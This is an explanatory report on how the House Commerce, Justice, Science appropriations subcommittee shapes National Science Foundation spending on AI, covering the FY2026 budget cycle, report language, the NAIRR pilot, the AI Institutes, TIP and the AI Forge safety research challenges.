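# How the House CJS Subcommittee funds artificial intelligence programs at the National Science Foundation

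## How does a House subcommittee decide what NSF spends on AI?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that funds research and education in the nonmedical sciences and engineering, mostly through grants to universities. Its artificial intelligence programs include the National AI Research Institutes, a set of multi-university research centers, and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and training. Congress must approve a new appropriation for NSF each year. The Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee) writes the House's first draft.

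The subcommittee proposes a total for the large research account that pays for most of NSF's AI work, but it rarely writes a specific amount for AI into law. It tells the agency how to use the money in a report accompanying the bill. The total becomes law once the bill is enacted. Agencies generally follow the report's instructions, even though most of them are not legally binding.

### The subcommittee and its bill

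Hal Rogers, a Republican from Kentucky, chairs the subcommittee. Grace Meng, a Democrat from New York, is its ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party.

The subcommittee's bill covers much more than science. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists the Department of Commerce, including its weather forecasters and the Census Bureau; the Department of Justice, including the FBI and the federal prisons; NASA; NSF; and several small bodies such as the Legal Services Corporation. The bill totaled $82.6 billion for fiscal year (FY) 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. NSF's $8.75 billion was a little over a tenth of that.

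All of these agencies share one spending ceiling, so NSF competes with NASA, the federal prison system and others for money. In its FY2026 draft, the House Appropriations Committee held NASA's funding flat, raised the Drug Enforcement Administration's by 9 percent and the federal prison system's by 6 percent, and cut NSF's by $2.06 billion. These figures come from the committee's report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (House Report 119-272, 2025).

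### One budget cycle

The budget cycle begins when the president sends Congress a budget request, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares. The request includes draft bill text. For FY2027, the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026) contains the proposed legal wording for the research account, including the amount, $3,409,450,000. Congress can change that amount. NSF also sends a much longer justification, which breaks the request down by program.

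Members of Congress and outside groups also try to influence the subcommittee's decisions. According to *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne 2023), members file requests with each subcommittee, generally in late winter or early spring. Some ask for a level of funding, others for a particular sentence in the bill or the report. Outside groups write letters. The Coalition for National Science Funding, for example, asked House appropriators to maintain NAIRR, and it and other science groups sought $9.9 billion for NSF, according to *FYI*, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service.

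The subcommittee needs to know its share of total spending before it can settle its figures. The full Appropriations Committee in each chamber divides the year's discretionary money among twelve subcommittees, one for each regular spending bill. Budget specialists call these shares 302(b) suballocations, after a section of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Rogers can raise NSF's funding only by holding down other spending in the bill, unless the full committee enlarges his subcommittee's share.

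The subcommittee then debates and votes on the bill at a meeting called a markup, and the full committee does the same. Members can amend both the bill and the draft report at these meetings. The subcommittee approved the FY2026 bill on 15 July 2025 and the full committee approved it on 10 September, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. After the full committee's markup, members can no longer amend the report directly, though a floor amendment to the bill can undo a request in the report. fedbudgetguy records no House floor action on the FY2026 bill.

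The Senate Appropriations Committee had approved its own version on 17 July 2025. Negotiators from the two committees released a single text on 5 January 2026, with a joint explanatory statement that settles differences between the committees' reports. The House passed a package combining the CJS bill with two others on 8 January. The Senate passed it on 15 January, and President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded.

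NSF then draws up a spending plan that divides the account totals among its directorates (the agency's main divisions) and their programs, and submits the plan to the appropriators. For FY2026, congressional negotiators told NSF to cut no directorate by more than 5 percent from its FY2024 level. The Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills for Federal Science* (2026) credits this instruction to lobbying by scientists.

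If no bill is signed by 1 October, Congress has to pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's rate, or the agencies shut down. In FY2026, a 43-day shutdown was followed by a stopgap that lasted until 30 January. For FY2025, Congress never finished a regular CJS bill and held NSF at its FY2024 level of $9.06 billion for the whole year. That outcome leaves NSF without new instructions on AI from the subcommittee, because report language does not accompany formula-based continuing resolutions, even when they run all year (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress must act on FY2027 by 11 December 2026, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

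### NSF's accounts, and why AI has no line

Congress generally appropriates to NSF by account and leaves program detail to the accompanying documents, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) explains. There are six accounts. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the final FY2026 bill, with these sums:

| Account | What it pays for | FY2026, $ million |
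|---|---|---|
| Research and Related Activities (R&RA) | Research grants, centers, running costs of facilities | 7,176.50 |
| STEM Education | Education programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 938.25 |
| Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction | Large facilities, including a new supercomputing facility | 251.00 |
| Agency Operations and Award Management | Staff and administration | 355.00 |
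| Office of Inspector General | Audits and investigations | 24.16 |
| National Science Board | NSF's governing body | 5.09 |

The Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account receives 82 percent of NSF's funding. It supports the research directorates, including Computer and Information Science and Engineering, as well as the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which funds work to put research into use. The bill covers the whole account in one paragraph with one total. Congress singled out only polar research there, with up to $700 million, at least $118.8 million of it for Antarctic logistics. The paragraph has no figure for AI research, the AI institutes, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) or TIP.

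AI is hard to fund through a single budget line because the work is spread across many parts of the agency. NSF treats it as a crosscutting topic and reports a combined figure, which was $655.2 million in the FY2026 request. That figure and the R&RA account total can move in opposite directions. The same request would have cut R&RA by 58 percent while raising AI by 3 percent over FY2024. An appropriator who wants to protect AI can therefore push for a large R&RA total and let NSF divide it, or try to influence how NSF divides it through the committee report.

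### The grades of report language

Using the firmest verb in House Report 119-272, the committee "directs NSF to prioritize research that aligns with vital national security priorities" and names AI and quantum computing among those priorities. The order sets no dollar amount or deadline, and NSF could satisfy it in many ways.

When the committee "encourages" NSF to do something, it is making a request that NSF can decline without disobeying, though declining would disappoint the committee. The committee encouraged NSF to use TIP to expand partnerships with companies, to prioritize AI training at community colleges and at institutions that serve minority and rural students, and to support research on AI's implications for society.

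When the committee cares about an amount, it writes that its recommendation "includes" that amount. It recommended $25 million for the NAIRR pilot this way, the amount OMB had requested, and $205 million for Regional Innovation Engines, a TIP program that backs regional technology coalitions.

The committee provided "up to" $15.52 million for NSF's research security office, so NSF may spend less than that but not more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency funded by the same bill, offers a clearer example of how such wording can affect AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the final FY2026 statement, in which negotiators gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million to expand its AI work through the Center for AI Standards and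 Innovation. NIST must spend at least the $55 million, but it could spend almost nothing on the expansion and still comply.

The committee also demands information by a deadline. NSF had to brief it within 90 days of enactment, by 23 April 2026, on the NAIRR pilot's progress, the requirements for a full-scale NAIRR, and the budget for later years. A briefing does not allocate money, but it gives the subcommittee material for its next bill. It is also easier to check whether NSF has given a briefing than whether it has followed a general order to prioritize AI.

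### What survives the negotiation with the Senate

The House committee's FY2026 bill never became law, but most of its instructions remained in effect. Under the joint explanatory statement, excerpted on the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* page, language in the House and Senate reports carries the same weight as language in the statement itself. Agencies should comply with it unless the negotiators specifically said otherwise.

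Negotiations with the Senate can override the House committee's decisions. The House committee had provided $25 million for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The Senate committee provided $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the negotiators settled on $30 million. The House had also accepted OMB's proposal to fold STEM Education into the Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account, but the final law kept the two accounts separate.

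Nothing contradicted the House's order on AI and quantum computing or its encouragement of TIP in this way, and COSSA treats both as part of the final agreement. The same rule preserves the Senate's language, including a reminder to NSF that TIP's success depends on basic research across the disciplines. COSSA reads that passage as a guard against TIP growing at the other directorates' expense. NSF itself has to reconcile the passage with the House's encouragement of TIP.

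### How far the language binds

None of these verbs legally binds NSF on its own. Aherne explains that, under the Constitution, a statute has to pass both chambers and go to the president, and a committee report does neither. The same general rule appears in a legal analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), along with one exception, incorporation by reference. Congress can provide in the bill itself that a passage or table from the accompanying documents has the force of law.

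For FY2026, Congress required by law that each purpose in the statement's table for NSF's STEM Education account receive at least the amount shown. It did the same for NASA's science account but not for NSF's Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account, which includes NAIRR. The $30 million for NAIRR is therefore an instruction, not a legal minimum.

Section 505 of the law gives R&RA programs some protection from reprogramming, the shifting of money between programs after Congress has appropriated it. NSF must notify both Appropriations Committees 30 days before it eliminates a program, cuts one by 5 percent, or increases one by more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less. It does not need the committees' consent. The House committee's report had described looser terms, with 15 days' notice and a 10 percent threshold. If the NAIRR pilot counts as a program for this purpose, a cut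 of $1.5 million would require notice.

In practice, agencies comply largely because they have to ask Congress for money every year. Aherne cites a political scientist's observation that people expect agencies to take committee reports almost as seriously as the law. In its FY2026 report, the House committee warned that reprogramming depends on "comity" between Congress and the executive branch, and that if comity fails, the committee may write program limits into the statute and take away the agency's freedom to move funds.

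NSF tested that understanding within months. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) described an 18 June memo that cut one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate by 30 percent from its FY2025 level of $260 million. The biology directorate lost $200 million. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative that the FY2026 budget had not funded. The 5 percent limit applies to whole directorates, so the cut to a single unit does not by itself breach it. The biology cut is harder to reconcile with the limit, because $200 million is about a quarter of the roughly $790 million that the directorate had in FY2024. Since Congress put the limit in the explanatory statement and not in the R&RA paragraph, anyone trying to enforce it in court would start with a weak case.

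### Authorizers and appropriators

A different panel, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, writes the laws that create NSF's programs and define their purposes. These laws, called authorizations, can set a spending target but don't provide money. The committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, says the committee led the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directs agencies to support AI research. In June 2026 the committee also approved several bills to codify or support parts of the White House's AI Action Plan.

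In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026 but later appropriated less than half of that. For FY2027, the authorized amount is $18.9 billion, and the president requested about $4 billion. NSF was already short of money in 2021, when its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told the CJS subcommittee that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support.

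The appropriators defer to the authorizing committees on some matters, but not on funding. In House Report 119-272, they declined to act on OMB's plans to reorganize agencies because the authorizing committees had not yet considered them, although they accepted the merger of NSF's education account in the same report. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026) criticizes authorization bills that gave NSF obligations without the money to meet them. Any AI duty that the Science Committee adds without funding has to compete for money within the R&RA total that Rogers's subcommittee proposes.

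## What do NSF's AI programs do, and what do they cost?

NSF says on its web page *Super Intelligence* that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. The agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The FY2026 budget request implies a lower figure, roughly $636 million for FY2024, so the two figures probably cover different years or activities. Part of the money goes to NAIRR, the AI Institutes and TIP's AI programs, and much of the rest goes to individual research grants.

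### NAIRR, from task force to pilot

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR, a shared national resource for AI research, before anyone had agreed to fund it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up a task force to work out how the resource would operate and what it would cost.

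In its January 2023 final report, the task force estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that would pay for computing, data and other resources. The task force also expected the organization running NAIRR to need $55 million to $65 million a year.

Congress did not appropriate those sums. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed NSF to begin with a pilot, which it launched in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the pilot and recommended a permanent operating capability for NAIRR in its AI Action Plan that July. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026.

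The Biden administration requested $30 million for the pilot's second year, FY2025, but Congress set no amount for NAIRR that year. Neither that request nor the $30 million agreed for FY2026 is the pilot's full cost, because NSF built it largely on supercomputers and support services it was already funding.

### What a researcher gets

The pilot mainly provides access to resources, not cash. Researchers and teachers apply through its web portal, describing their project and the resources it needs. For a limited period, a successful applicant might receive time on a federally funded supercomputer, credit with a cloud company, or access to an AI model.

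Partners supply much of what the pilot offers through in-kind contributions of computing, data, AI models, licensed software and expertise. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run NAIRR, lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private-sector partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer when the pilot began. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

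NSF has also paid for training, workshops and demonstration projects, including work on secure computing environments for sensitive data. Researchers can offer their own datasets to the pilot.

Use of the pilot has grown quickly. In its first 18 months, it connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with AI resources. After two and a half years, the total was about 900, in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). About 500 of them joined in the most recent year, at nearly double the earlier monthly rate. NSF counts research projects instead, and reports over 800. Neither figure measures how much computing each project received or how many applicants the pilot turned away.

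### The operations center

On 2 September 2025, NSF began looking for an organization to run NAIRR. On 1 September 2026, it announced a five-year, $35 million award for the NAIRR Operations Center to the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin.

The center will build a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources. It will gradually take over work that separate teams now do for the pilot. NSF also wants a user forum with an elected chair and board, so researchers have a say in how the service develops.

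The award does not buy computing for researchers. Under NSF's terms, the center may not acquire or operate the main hardware that researchers use, conduct its own research projects, or run competitions to select and fund new resources. NAIRR's capacity therefore still depends on what other NSF programs, federal agencies and companies provide. Bruch quotes Dan Stanzione, the Texas center's director, saying that NSF's new Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas will supply infrastructure that NAIRR users need. NSF funds that facility's construction from its equipment account, separately from the NAIRR money.

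The award also does not make NAIRR permanent. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, and continued funding depends on the results, NAIRR's priorities and the money available. The center can apply for another five years.

### The regional hubs

On 4 August 2026, NSF announced a second way to expand access, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. In each hub, a group of universities and colleges will share computing across one or more states, preferably with state governments, companies and philanthropies.

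NSF's call for proposals, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), offers about $100 million. NSF expects to make ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. If ten hubs share the $100 million, they will receive an average of at most $2 million each per year. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026 and the next are due on 3 November 2027.

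NSF will pay for technical staff, coordination, faculty training and course materials. Each hub's members must raise the money for computers, cloud services, data and software themselves. NSF says Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support participants.

This arrangement could bring in far more computing than $100 million would buy. It could also favor places that already have computing resources, because applicants have to show that they have them or are acquiring them. To counter that, NSF asks hubs to serve smaller institutions and community colleges, and offers planning grants to regions that need more time.

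### Does any law make NAIRR permanent?

No law makes NAIRR permanent. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024, but Congress did not enact it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 as H.R. 2385 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*). The committee approved the new version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

A second proposal is part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. This proposal and the CREATE AI Act differ in how firmly they would commit NSF. The CREATE AI Act terms below come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026).

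| | CREATE AI Act, June 2026 text | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| When NSF must establish NAIRR | Only if its director judges the pilot successful | Within a year of enactment |
| Who oversees it | NSF's director, coordinating with other agencies | An NSF program office and a steering group chaired by OSTP's director |
| Main route for companies | Small businesses that have received federal agency funding | Firms under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, or designated start-ups |
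| Computing for AI safety | None reserved | A "significant percentage" for safety, security and other public-interest projects |
| Money | No amount; user fees allowed, with a free tier | No amount; user fees allowed, with a free tier, plus private donations |

Under either proposal, the CJS subcommittee would still decide funding each year. But enacting the CREATE AI Act would help supporters in budget negotiations, because they would be defending a program that Congress had formally established.

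The Great American draft is harder to pass because it covers much more than research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the draft would combine NAIRR with safety rules for the most advanced AI models and override many state AI laws. In July, House members introduced a separate bill based on the draft's audit and transparency proposals, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected in Congress.

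### The AI Institutes

The National AI Research Institutes have a firmer legal basis because Congress provided for a network of them in the same 2020 act that created the NAIRR task force. NSF made the first seven awards in 2020, and by July 2025 the network had grown to 29 institutes.

Each institute works on one theme and usually receives $16 million to $20 million over five years. At $4 million a year each, 29 institutes would cost $116 million a year. NSF does not pay all of that, because the Department of Agriculture has funded institutes on farming and food, and the Simons Foundation shares the cost of two on astronomy.

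In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and an organization to coordinate the network, with Capital One and Intel as partners. Three of the five institutes are renewals from the 2020 group, at the University of Texas at Austin, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cornell's new institute will work on AI for discovering materials, and Brown's will work on AI assistants.

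The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is an example of this model. NSF and NIST announced it in May 2023 with $20 million in funding. The University of Maryland leads it, with partners including George Washington University and Morgan State University. Computer scientists, social scientists and legal scholars there work together to study how people come to trust an AI system, whether that trust is justified, and how the people a system affects can help design it.

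An institute pays a chosen team to pursue a research program, while NAIRR gives many separate teams the tools for projects often funded from other sources. The CREATE AI Act would require the institutes to coordinate with NAIRR by using its resources and contributing their own.

### TIP

NSF created TIP, its directorate for putting research into use, in March 2022. It was the agency's first new directorate in more than 30 years. Congress wrote it into law that August in the CHIPS and Science Act.

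TIP had about $618 million in FY2024, around 7 percent of NSF's budget. One of its largest commitments is the Regional Innovation Engines program. NSF announced the first ten Engines in January 2024. Each received $15 million for its first two years and could receive up to $160 million over ten years. The House committee recommended $205 million for the Engines in FY2026, about a third of TIP's FY2024 budget.

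TIP's share of NSF's AI spending is hard to infer from its budget. The Engines also cover fields such as water, energy and farming, so only part of their funding counts as AI. TIP shares other AI programs with other directorates. For example, the computing directorate leads the regional hubs in partnership with TIP and the education directorate. A cut to either TIP or computing research could therefore weaken the AI programs they share.

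### Research on AI safety and trustworthiness

TIP is also involved in AI Forge, NSF's most direct current effort on AI safety. NSF developed the program with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and works on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the program's purpose as making AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security uses.

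In June 2026, NSF and DARPA published 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research is meant to make a model's behavior and decisions understandable to people. Control research is meant to find evidence that a model will stay within set limits, and ways to keep meaningful human control over more capable systems. Robustness research is meant to help systems withstand deliberate attacks.

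University teams can seek $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The request for information that preceded the funding competition drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. That number indicates strong interest among universities, though answering such a request takes far less effort than writing a full proposal.

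In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. TRAILS receives about $4 million a year on average. Both amounts are small compared with $700 million, but they exclude individual grants on topics such as security, fairness and interpretability.

NAIRR could also support safety research without a large new grant program. Its four official goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust," and the pilot's first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI. The Great American draft would give such projects priority when demand for computing exceeds supply. But it defines them so broadly that any project in the public interest could qualify, so the reserved share might not all go to safety.

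### Is the NAIRR pilot large enough?

The case for publicly funded computing begins with unequal access. NSF says many researchers and educators lack the tools to study basic AI questions or train students, and it describes access across the country as "highly uneven." Well-funded companies can choose which questions to study on their own computers. Public computing lets academics pursue work with little commercial value, including independent tests of the companies' models, and lets students learn on equipment their colleges could not afford.

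The CREATE AI Act has support in industry as well as universities. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, among the bill's supporters. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* notes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also endorsed it.

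The pilot is very small compared with the task force's plan. The plan's estimate of $2.6 billion over six years averages $433 million a year, and the $30 million for FY2026 is about 7 percent of that. The operations center's $7 million a year is 11 to 13 percent of what the task force expected an operator to need.

The 7 percent figure excludes donated resources and computing that the government funds elsewhere. Nvidia and Microsoft pledged $50 million at launch. Spread over two years, that would add $25 million a year to the $30 million, for a total of $55 million, or about 13 percent of the task force's average. Counting supercomputers funded by NSF and the Department of Energy would raise the total further, though researchers in other fields also need those machines. The pilot remains far smaller than the planned NAIRR unless partners are supplying several hundred million dollars' worth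 of computing a year.

Another objection is that NAIRR duplicates industry, since cloud companies already rent out advanced chips and NSF could add money for computing to ordinary research grants. Such grants might suit an established laboratory that knows what it needs, but they would be less useful to a small college without specialist staff. They also would not give researchers the shared portal, training or access to several suppliers that NAIRR offers.

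Dependence on industry is a more serious concern. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's social effects, warned in 2021 that a NAIRR built on commercial clouds could strengthen the largest technology companies. Donors can also reduce their contributions, and researchers may hesitate to criticize a company whose credits they need. Both proposed laws would allow a mix of public and private resources, and the Great American draft would forbid relying on only one cloud provider. Reducing the dependence much further would require more public computing, and so more money from Congress.

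The Trump administration has so far favored sharing the cost. In NSF's announcement of the hubs, OSTP director Michael Kratsios argued that regional partners could reach a scale that "no federal program, could achieve alone." That may prove true in states with willing donors and large universities, but researchers elsewhere will depend more on the national resource.

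## What did the White House propose for FY2026, and how did the House respond?

For FY2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent, from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, but said it would keep funding level for research on AI and quantum information science. The House committee proposed a smaller cut of $2.06 billion and set no minimum for AI as a whole. Congress ultimately gave NSF $8.75 billion, much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's.

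### Did the request hold AI level?

It did for AI overall, but not for the AI Institutes or TIP. NSF compared its request with FY2024 because it had not settled its FY2025 program budgets. FY2024 is a fair substitute, since Congress had extended that year's funding through FY2025. The main difference is $234 million for building research facilities, which Congress approved for FY2025 as emergency spending and President Trump canceled. Without that money, the proposed cut to NSF was 56 percent.

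*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's request, shows AI spending rising 3 percent over two years, from $635.65 million to $655.23 million. Inflation would probably have more than offset the increase.

The request would also have moved AI money between fields. The computing directorate, which accounted for over half of NSF's AI spending, would have lost $57.6 million, or 17 percent of its AI funding. AI spending would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Mathematics and the physical sciences would have gained $17 million. The request favored using AI in other sciences over the computing research that produces new AI methods, although some of the mathematics money was for AI theory.

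The National Science Foundation's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) proposed cutting funding for the AI Institutes by 22 percent, from $52.28 million to $40.88 million, to be shared among 22 institutes. That is an average of about $1.9 million each, less than half the usual $4 million a year. Part of the drop may be because the five-year awards made in 2020 were ending.

The NAIRR pilot had no enacted FY2025 funding level to maintain in FY2026. OMB proposed $25 million, which was $5 million less than the Biden administration had requested for FY2025.

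NSF listed TIP as a "critical activity" alongside AI and quantum research but proposed cutting its budget by 43 percent, from $617.9 million to $350 million. TIP's AI spending would have stayed at $72.23 million, so the rest of the directorate would have lost about half its money. Funding for the ten Regional Innovation Engines would have fallen from $43.45 million to $13.88 million, according to the request's table of research centers. NSF also credited its first $150 million in the Engines with attracting more than $1 billion in matching commitments.

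### The House committee's bill

The CJS subcommittee approved its bill by 9 votes to 6 in July 2025, and the full committee approved it by 34 to 28 in September, with every Democrat opposed. The bill gave NSF $7.0 billion, 23 percent below FY2025 but $3.1 billion above the White House request.

The committee put all $3.1 billion into R&RA. For NSF's other accounts, it accepted OMB's figures, including a 21 percent cut to the account that pays for staff and administration. NSF had justified that cut as suitable for an agency with a $3.9 billion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the House bill, NSF would have had to manage nearly twice as much research and education money with a staff budget designed for that smaller agency.

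The bill used all of the subcommittee's $76.824 billion share of discretionary spending, so there was no unused money to offer NSF. The House Appropriations Committee lists four hearings that informed the bill, none of them on NSF. They covered the federal prisons, the FBI, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department.

The committee included $25 million for the NAIRR pilot and required a briefing on it. It also gave general instructions to favor AI and quantum computing, expand TIP's partnerships and support research on AI's effects on society, but attached no money to them. Its $205 million for the Engines was equal to almost 60 percent of what OMB had wanted for all of TIP.

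The committee also supported the computing that AI research needs. It provided the $201 million OMB requested for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility and urged NSF to make "timely and significant investments in high-performance computing," citing competition from China. It backed new AI courses and asked NSF to include AI in CyberCorps, a scholarship program for future government cybersecurity staff.

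The NSF section of the committee's report does not mention the AI Institutes. NSF could still have funded them from R&RA, but the committee did not instruct it to reverse OMB's proposed cut.

### How large was the research cut?

The committee described its R&RA figure of $6,373 million as $803.5 million below FY2025, a cut of 11 percent. That comparison understates the reduction, because the bill also moved STEM Education into R&RA. Education had its own $1,172 million in FY2025, so a like-for-like comparison has to add the two accounts together:

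- FY2025: $7,176.5 million + $1,172.0 million = $8,348.5 million
- House bill: $6,373.0 million for both
- Reduction: $1,975.5 million, or 23.7 percent

The effect on research alone would have depended on how NSF divided the account, because the committee did not say how much should go to education. Research would have fallen by 15 percent if NSF had given education only the $288.4 million in the request, and by 28 percent if it had kept education at its FY2025 level.

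### The Senate's bill and the final law

The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion for NSF, almost the same as in FY2025. It kept R&RA funding flat and left STEM Education as a separate account, but cut it by 15 percent. The Senate's CJS bill contained $2.9 billion more in discretionary funding than the House's, enough to cover the $2 billion difference between their NSF proposals.

The final law, Public Law 119-74, followed the Senate on research and the House on staffing and construction, where the House had followed OMB. The table lists the main amounts in millions of dollars.

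| | FY2025 | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 9,060.0 | 3,903.2 | 7,000.0 | 9,000.0 | 8,750.0 |
| R&RA | 7,176.5 | 2,987.7 | 6,373.0, including education | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 |
| STEM Education | 1,172.0 | 288.4 | No separate sum | 1,000.0 | 938.3 |
| R&RA and STEM Education together | 8,348.5 | 3,276.2 | 6,373.0 | 8,176.5 | 8,114.8 |
| Staff and administration | 448.0 | 355.0 | 355.0 | 444.0 | 355.0 |
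| Facilities construction | 234.0, later canceled | 251.0 | 251.0 | 350.0 | 251.0 |
| NAIRR pilot | No set amount | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Regional Innovation Engines | No set amount | 13.9 for the ten existing Engines | 205 | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |

The request shows STEM Education separately here for comparison, although OMB also wanted to merge the accounts.

The Senate committee was firmer than the House on AI funding but didn't ask for more than the White House had. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) provided "not less than the fiscal year 2024 enacted level for AI research." NSF counted about $636 million in AI spending that year, so the White House's proposed $655 million would have met the requirement. The Senate and White House plans differed mainly in how much they gave the rest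 of NSF.

The Senate committee also encouraged research into why AI models reach their decisions. It asked NSF to report what a full NAIRR would need under the task force's $2.6 billion plan. The House committee did not mention that plan in its own request for a briefing.

The FY2025 funding law required agencies to submit spending plans. The Senate committee complained that NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department had "failed to provide substantive spending plans," so it proposed giving all three less freedom to transfer money between accounts.

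The final law gave NSF 3 percent less than in FY2025. STEM Education lost 20 percent and administration lost 21 percent, while R&RA was not cut before adjusting for inflation. Negotiators limited cuts to any directorate to 5 percent, so the computing directorate should receive at least $940 million and TIP at least $587 million. The White House had requested $346 million for computing and $350 million for TIP.

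### The dispute over the House bill

Republicans on the House committee argued that federal spending was growing unsustainably and that even agencies with important missions had to accept cuts. They reserved increases for what they considered urgent needs, including fighting fentanyl and countering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, would have received 59 percent more. The Republican bill still gave NSF $3.1 billion more than the president had requested.

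The argument about growth fits NSF poorly. The Congressional Research Service found that, after inflation, the agency's FY2025 funding was only $195 million above its FY2003 level and had declined every year since FY2020.

The argument about priorities is stronger, because the subcommittee was working under a fixed spending ceiling. It proposed increases totaling about $1.66 billion for export controls, drug enforcement, prisons, the Marshals Service and aid to state and local police. Canceling all of them would have restored about four-fifths of the money cut from NSF. Restoring the rest would have required cuts to other programs or a larger share of funds from the full committee.

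Rosa DeLauro and Grace Meng, the senior Democrats on the full committee and the subcommittee respectively, wrote a joint dissent. They called the research cuts perhaps the most shortsighted part of the bill and warned that the United States would fall behind in technology. They also objected to large cuts at NIST, which they credited with helping industry work on AI and quantum technology.

They described the bill as "a nearly total decimation of STEM education," a result the text allowed but did not require. The bill removed education's separate account and its guaranteed total, leaving NSF to choose the amount. The committee still recommended money for some education programs, including $26 million for tribal colleges, which was more than the Senate committee proposed.

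DeLauro and Meng also questioned whether the administration would spend what Congress provided. A week before the committee's vote, President Trump had asked Congress to cancel funds that were due to expire 34 days later. OMB froze the money in the meantime and said it would let the funds lapse. The two Democrats called this unlawful, arguing that when Congress names an amount without saying "up to" or "at least," the agency must spend exactly that amount.

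Scientific societies objected to the size of the cuts and to the choice of programs to cut. Several had sought $9.9 billion for NSF, $2.9 billion more than the House committee proposed. *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies*, from the American Educational Research Association, highlighted the education programs that would receive nothing under the request, including NSF's core program of education research and its program for improving undergraduate science teaching. The education directorate would have concentrated its remaining money on AI, quantum science, biotechnology and nuclear science.

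### Can NSF protect AI while cutting the research around it?

The administration justified protecting AI by arguing that a smaller NSF should concentrate on work that complements private research and most benefits the economy and US technological leadership. Cutting every field equally would ignore differences in their value.

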